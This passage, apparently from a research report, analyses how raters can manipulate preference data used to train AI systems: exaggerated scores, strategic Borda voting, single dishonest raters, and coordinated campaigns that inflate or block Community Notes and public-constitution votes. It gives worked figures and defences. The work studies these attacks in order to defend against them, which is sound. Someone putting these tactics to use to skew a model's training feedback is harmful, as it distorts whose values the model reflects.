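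Verification can help or hurt, depending on who refuses it. In the table, if false members pass the check and half of B refuses it, the result is worse than with no check, much as Mercer found with the voter file. Even if the check catches every false member, the refusals mean that B's 30% comes from 50 people, and the standard error of B's support for X rises from three points to four. If the people who refuse hold different views from those who accept, giving more weight to those who accept will not represent those who refuse. Refusal may be especially common among people with reason to fear exposure, such as undocumented migrants.

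A developer can verify that each account belongs to a different person without verifying that person's group. This stops duplicates without requiring minorities to prove their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, which many people could not do anyway. An independent organisation could do the checking and tell the developer only that an account is unique. People could still lie about their group, but each false claim would require a separate person.

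**Screening for careless or automated answers** is less intrusive, but mistakes do more harm in a small group. Removing five honest people from B takes away 5% of the evidence about that group, compared with about 0.6% for A. Researchers also can't reliably distinguish someone who used AI to correct their grammar from someone who let it write the whole answer, so a strict filter could exclude people working in a second language. In Xu and Malkin's study, disabling copy and paste reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk, but data quality fell. Asking people not to use AI is free. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked appeared to use it, though few people on that platform did anyway.

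Keeping the weights secret makes it harder for raters to work out which group is most worth falsely claiming to belong to. It offers little protection against people who already assume that certain groups are in demand, and it prevents real members of those groups from checking how much influence they have. A developer can publish the weights after every rater has described themselves, but this protects only a single round of collection, because everyone will know in the next round which groups were given the most weight.

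## Misreported preferences and coordinated voting

Raters can also gain influence by reporting preferences they don't hold. Identity checks don't stop this, and the incentive to do it depends on how the developer combines the feedback.

### Exaggerated scores

Suppose five raters give an answer scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and −4 on a scale from −10 to 10. The average is 1.6. If the last rater reports −10 instead, the average drops to 0.4, which is closer to that rater's real view. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes the same incentive to exaggerate on expert panels, where a member who thinks the other estimates are too low can pull the average up by overstating their own. The median, or middle score, is 3 whether the last rater reports −4 or −10.

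Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median is strategyproof if a rater's only aim is to bring the group's score closer to their own. A rater whose score is below the median can't lower the median by scoring even lower, and scoring above it could only move it further away. But raters often care about which answer wins. Suppose five raters score answer X at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9, and the median score for answer Y is 5. The rater who gave X a 6 gave Y a 7. If this rater scores X at 0 instead, X's median falls from 6 to 4, and Y wins.

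The median also ignores honest strength of feeling. If the last rater in the first example sincerely rated the answer −10, the median would still be 3. In the earlier example where 90% of people slightly prefer an answer that deeply offends the other 10%, the median favours that answer.

A developer can give low scores more influence without rewarding exaggeration. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) describes economist Hervé Moulin's family of strategyproof rules, which add fixed "phantom" votes before taking the median. Adding 500 phantom votes of −10 to the scores of 1,000 equally weighted raters produces the score that a quarter of the raters fall below. A minority of more than a quarter can then hold an answer's score down by reporting honestly. The paper also notes that taking a separate median for each item fails when the amounts must add up to a fixed total. For example,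 if three participants each give all 100 points to a different principle, the median for every principle is 0.

Group weights change how much people can gain by exaggerating their preferences. In the table below, everyone in group A scores an answer at 3 and everyone in group B scores it at −4.

| Basis for the weights | B's share | Average if B is honest | Average if B reports −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
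| Raw pool | 10% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Population | 30% | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Two equal groups | 50% | −0.5 | −3.5 |

With population weights, B can turn a positive average negative by exaggerating. Each member of B has almost four times as much to gain from exaggeration as each member of A. The weighted median is 3 in the first two rows whatever B reports. With equal groups, any value between the two groups' scores is a median, and if the developer takes the midpoint, a group can again gain by exaggerating.

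A would probably exaggerate its scores in response. If everyone in A reported 10 and everyone in B reported −10, the population-weighted average would be 4, much further from B's view than the honest 0.9. The average was attractive because it reflected how strongly people felt, but the scores would now show only which side each person was on.

### Why Borda count invites misreporting

Raters have less room to exaggerate when they compare answers, because they can only choose one or the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues studied systems that choose between two answers, assuming that the questions in training match those in use. They proved that standard training on pooled comparisons then affects people exactly as if the system picked a rater at random for each question and copied one of that rater's choices. A rater who slightly prefers X, and would honestly choose it 60% of the time, therefore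 gains by choosing it every time. But nobody can gain by lying if honest raters always choose the answer they prefer.

This result does not cover a system trained to produce the highest-scoring of many answers. Standard training ranks answers by Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this rule is well known to give participants a reason to misreport their preferences. An answer's score depends on its average win rate, so a rater can help a favourite by voting against its strongest rival in every comparison, including those where the favourite doesn't appear.

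In the earlier population, answer Z is a compromise between X and Y. With population weights, 42% of people rank X first, Z second and Y last. If everyone is honest, Z has the highest Borda count, but the supporters of X can lower Z's count by choosing Y over Z.

| Share of the population that falsely ranks Y above Z | Borda count of X | Borda count of Y | Borda count of Z | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
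| 0% | 50.5% | 35% | 64.5% | Z |
| 20% | 50.5% | 45% | 54.5% | Z |
| 30% | 50.5% | 50% | 49.5% | X |
| 42% | 50.5% | 56% | 43.5% | Y |

The tactic works only if between 28% and 31% of the population uses it. If fewer do, Z still wins, and if more do, the winner is Y, which these people like least. They would have to coordinate and know roughly how everyone else was voting.

Even when misreporting succeeds, the gain may be small. If the starting model gives all three answers equally often and β is 0.1, honest reporting produces a system that gives Z about 98% of the time. When 30% misreport, the scores are almost level, so the system gives X 38% of the time, Y 33% and Z 29%. X's supporters gain only if the value they place on Z is below roughly the midpoint between their values for Y and X. The rest of the population gets Z, the compromise that most people preferred to either alternative,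 much less often.

Group weights determine who has a reason to lie. In the raw pool of 1,000 raters, X wins if everyone reports honestly, with a Borda count of 63.5% against 61.5% for Z. Raters who prefer Z have a reason to lie here, because Z would win if just 41 of those who rank Z first and X second claimed to like X least. When the two groups are weighted equally, Z leads by so much that no set of raters who share a ranking could get a result they prefer by this kind of lie. Reweighting can therefore make manipulation harder or easier, depending on how close it brings the leading answers.

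*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with three or more options, Borda count and all similar points-based rules put no limit on the ratio of a voter's benefit from lying to their benefit from honesty. The proof uses a voter who gets nothing by being honest and something by lying, so the ratio is infinite however small the gain. This rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how much a typical rater could gain. Some other rules do limit the gain, as Kim and colleagues proved for the proportional rule described earlier.

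### What one dishonest rater can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined methods that try to maximise total welfare, the sum of how much each rater values the result. They assumed that the value a rater places on an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features, and that a dishonest rater chooses according to a false set of weights.

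In one example, the first rater cares only about one feature, such as detail, and the second only about another, such as warmth. Answer 1 scores 0.5 on both features, while answer 2 scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth, so answer 1 has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, answer 1's apparent total falls to 0.5 while answer 2's stays at 0.75. Answer 2 then wins, and the first rater gets an answer worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5.

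Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In an example that follows their construction, ten raters each value one answer at 0.99 and a second answer at 0. An eleventh values the first at 0 and the second at 0.01, but claims to value the second at 10, the highest strength allowed. The method chooses the second answer, and total welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.01. Damage on this scale requires everyone else's preferences to be mild compared with the maximum that one person can claim. A developer could prevent it by putting all raters on the same scale, but that would also discard real differences in how strongly they feel.

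Max-min training is not strategyproof either. Suppose the second rater now values detail and warmth equally, with a weight of one half on each. Answer 1 gives both raters 0.5, while answer 2 gives the first rater 0.75 and the second 0.375, so the method chooses answer 1. If the first rater again pretends to dislike warmth, answer 1 appears to give that rater nothing, and the method chooses answer 2 because it favors whoever seems worst off. The first rater actually gets 0.75 from answer 2, twice as much as the second rater.

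In the running example, the reward scale determines whether a group gains by understating or exaggerating its preference. If each group's less-liked answer is set at zero, max-min training favours the group with the weaker preference and gives X 61% of the time. If 10 of the 90 members of B who prefer Y chose X instead, B's preference would look weaker and X would appear 50% of the time. If 30 did so, X would appear only 23% of the time. If each group's preferred answer is set at zero, B would instead gain by appearing unanimous. A has the same incentives, so both groups could end up misreporting their preferences.

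### The cost of removing the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a fully strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or 0.1% with 1,000 raters.

The argument rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. It holds that a strategyproof voting rule, meaning one where nobody can ever gain by lying, must be a dictatorship if it has no randomness and can produce at least three different winners. In a dictatorship, one fixed voter always gets their favourite. Any method that turns raters' preferences into an answer can serve as a voting rule, with the answers as candidates. A strategyproof method without randomness must therefore always pick one fixed rater's favourite or have at most two possible answers.

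In both cases, the total value to raters can be far below the best possible. Suppose each of k raters values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. If the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, the method achieves a total of about 1 when it could have achieved almost k. If the method only ever chooses between two answers, everyone may prefer a third, and the total may be close to 0.

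The limit also applies to lotteries. By an extension of the theorem, a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed answers. Suppose every rater has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. Choosing the second choice would give a total of almost k, while drawing one rater's favourite at random gives about 1. Strategyproof methods therefore have the most trouble with good compromises, which may be nobody's favourite.

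This is a worst case, and real preferences may be much easier to combine. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the lottery, which follows one randomly chosen person's view, on data about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and AI answers. The data on AI answers came from 2,387 raters in Community Alignment. The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on all four datasets. The researchers modeled preferences over only five to 20 features of each option, so the test would miss disagreements about anything else.

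They also show that the lottery remains strategyproof with any group weights, provided the developer fixes the weights before seeing the reports. Post-stratification meets this condition if people describe themselves honestly. Max-min training doesn't, because a group's weight depends on how badly served its members appear to be.

### Taking the median of raters' values

Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions about the problem to avoid the 1/k limit. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates how much each rater values each feature, with an uncertainty range for each estimate. It then takes the median across raters for each feature separately, and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable values within those ranges.

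The median limits each rater to something close to a vote on whether the system should have more or less of a feature. A rater already counted as wanting more detail changes nothing by claiming to want it ten times as much. With perfect estimates, no rater can gain by lying. With n comparisons from each rater and d features, the possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), as long as the comparisons cover the full range of policies that the system might adopt.

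This requires that the developer can adjust each feature independently. A detailed answer can also be warm, but it can't easily be short. If features conflict, a rater may gain by misreporting their preference on one to influence another.

The amount of data is another obstacle. The bound on lost welfare includes a term that grows as k√(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. If we ignore constants, with 1,000 raters and ten features this term falls below 1 only when each rater has made more than ten million comparisons. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67. The real loss could be much smaller than the bound, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't measure it.

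The welfare guarantee also relies on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows. This assumption is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not when a minority feels strongly. If 70% of people value a feature at 1 and 30% value it at −5, the average is −0.8 and the median is 1, however many raters there are. The method would add more of the feature whether the 30% were sincere or exaggerating.

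### Paying for honest answers

Another approach is to make honesty profitable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two kinds of payment scheme. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) schemes charge each participant for the loss their report causes others, so people who exaggerate to change the result pay for it. Peer prediction schemes pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's, which helps when there is no correct answer to check against.

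The simplest peer scheme pays raters for agreement, which can penalise a minority for being honest. In the raw pool, 73% of raters choose X, so a member of B who is paid for matching a randomly chosen rater would earn the payment 73% of the time by choosing X and only 27% of the time by choosing Y. Comparing members of B only with each other would reverse the incentive, but the few who prefer X would then have a reason to hide it. Bayesian truth serum, a more elaborate scheme, also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

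Developers can also reward honest raters with more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes a scheme that is meant to give honest workers more influence or payment over time than they could get by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that adjusts weights as it identifies the most accurate rater. On a question of values, a scheme like this could treat an unusual view as inaccurate and gradually undo the extra weight that B received from post-stratification.

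Paying for honest answers may not work at all on people who want to change the system, since a few cents matter little compared with a political goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payment schemes are often impractical. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that most work on incentives assumes contracted professionals, but companies can also collect preferences from unvetted ordinary users.

### Coordinated voting on Community Notes

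Group-aware consensus, which Anthropic used to select principles for its public constitution, requires support from every opinion group, so a large one-sided campaign can't pass a rule alone. The best evidence on how well this kind of protection works comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter). Contributors write notes about misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The system shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

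The core algorithm predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

and estimates all of these from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the support and the note's helpfulness score remains low. The system usually requires a helpfulness score above 0.40.

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in this approach. Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, a coordinated group could make its accounts appear to hold opposing views and then have them all support the same note. The researchers simulated this on the platform's published data. The table shows the share of recent notes that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift over the threshold. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how varied the accounts' apparent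 viewpoints could be.

| Notes | Share that could cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Rated clearly unhelpful | 0% |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 0.5–1.0% |
| Lower-scoring half | 7.0–10.7% |
| All notes below the threshold | 27.2–31.6% |

The requirement for agreement therefore protects well against notes that nearly everyone rejects, but much less well against borderline ones. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, because the algorithm may attribute the rating to the note's slant instead of its quality.

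The platform has since added a defence based on this research. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. A group can't choose which notes its members are asked to rate, so it needs far more accounts, about 100 times as many if the platform asked 1% of contributors. As further safeguards, the platform also looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and recalculates scores without the most active raters.

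The figures in the table are for the core algorithm without these safeguards. They also leave out the genuine ratings a note attracts once it is public, which might cause it to be hidden again. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for the company that runs it.

Raters can also coordinate to block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the open-source Community Notes algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some of the raters deliberately marked down helpful notes with a particular slant. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while other notes were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by slant, manipulators making up as little as 5% of the total could block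 at least 90% of the targeted notes.

The algorithm has a filter that removes raters who disagree too often with the final decisions. In simulations where bad raters marked down helpful notes of every kind, the filter stopped working once they made up about 12% of all raters. By then they were influencing the decisions that the filter used to judge them. Screening raters for agreement with the majority has the same weakness.

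Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. In their simulations, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. This check requires an independent way to tell which side a note favours, because the algorithm's own estimates become unreliable. The simulated raters are simpler than real ones. Even without bad raters, the algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes, so bad raters may not be the cause of some suppression.

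### What carries over to public constitutions

Group-aware consensus uses a different formula, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But Polis also groups people by how they vote, which is the feature that makes manipulation possible.

Giving each opinion group equal influence over a constitution protects a small group, but also makes that group the easiest place to organise a veto, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose group A has 900 participants, group B has 100, and a rule needs a score of 0.723, the cut-off in Anthropic's project. A rule with 88% support in each group passes with 0.77. If six supporters in B withdrew, the score would fall to 0.72 and the rule would fail. Blocking it from within A would take 53 people.

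Passing a rule that B rejects is much harder. The rule that A favours, with 95% support in A and 70% in B, would need about 26 extra supporters whom Polis had placed in B. A rule to give answer X, which only 10% of B supports, would need more than 800. As with Community Notes, coordinated voting is mainly a risk in borderline cases.

The design of Anthropic's project made such campaigns difficult. A survey company recruited the participants for a single round, staff reviewed the statements, and the cut-off depended on how many principles the researchers needed at the end. Community Notes, by contrast, runs continuously, lets contributors choose what to rate, and publishes its ratings and code. A developer that invited the public to vote on a constitution online would face more of the risks that Community Notes faces. Mistakes could also last longer, because a principle affects the model until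 the developer retrains it, while a bad note can disappear within hours.

Asking a random sample of participants to vote on each statement, then comparing the result with the open vote, would work for constitutions too. The difficulty is again that some groups are small. A sample of 200 from these 1,000 participants would include about 20 members of B. If 88% of B supported a rule, the sample's estimate would have a standard error of about seven points, so the two votes could easily differ enough to look suspicious even if everyone had voted honestly. Sampling more people from B would reduce this error.

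Participants may also try to influence which statements other people see. In *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that showing people a summary of each side's views can reward those who submit proposals more extreme than they really want. They support this hypothesis with worked examples.

### Has this happened in AI training?

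The studies of preference training above prove what raters could gain by misreporting their preferences, but do not document anyone doing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats strategic feedback as an unsolved design problem. Related systems provide more evidence. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating on Community Notes, and Selvam and colleagues cite research showing that strategic votes can inflate the rankings of language models on public leaderboards.

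Contracted raters have less reason to vote strategically. They seldom know how a company combines their choices, and they may lose their jobs if they disagree too often with its instructions. Conitzer and colleagues accept that ignorance of the rules can reduce strategic voting, but warn against relying on it, just as computer security shouldn't rely on secrecy. Ordinary users whose feedback is used in training don't risk their jobs by voting strategically, and they can organise in public.

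Misreporting would also be hard to detect in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic inconsistency in two preference datasets, and removing the most inconsistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to people answering questions they have no settled opinion on. Someone promoting a cause would probably answer more consistently than an honest rater who was unsure, so filtering out inconsistent raters would keep the campaigner and might remove the honest rater.
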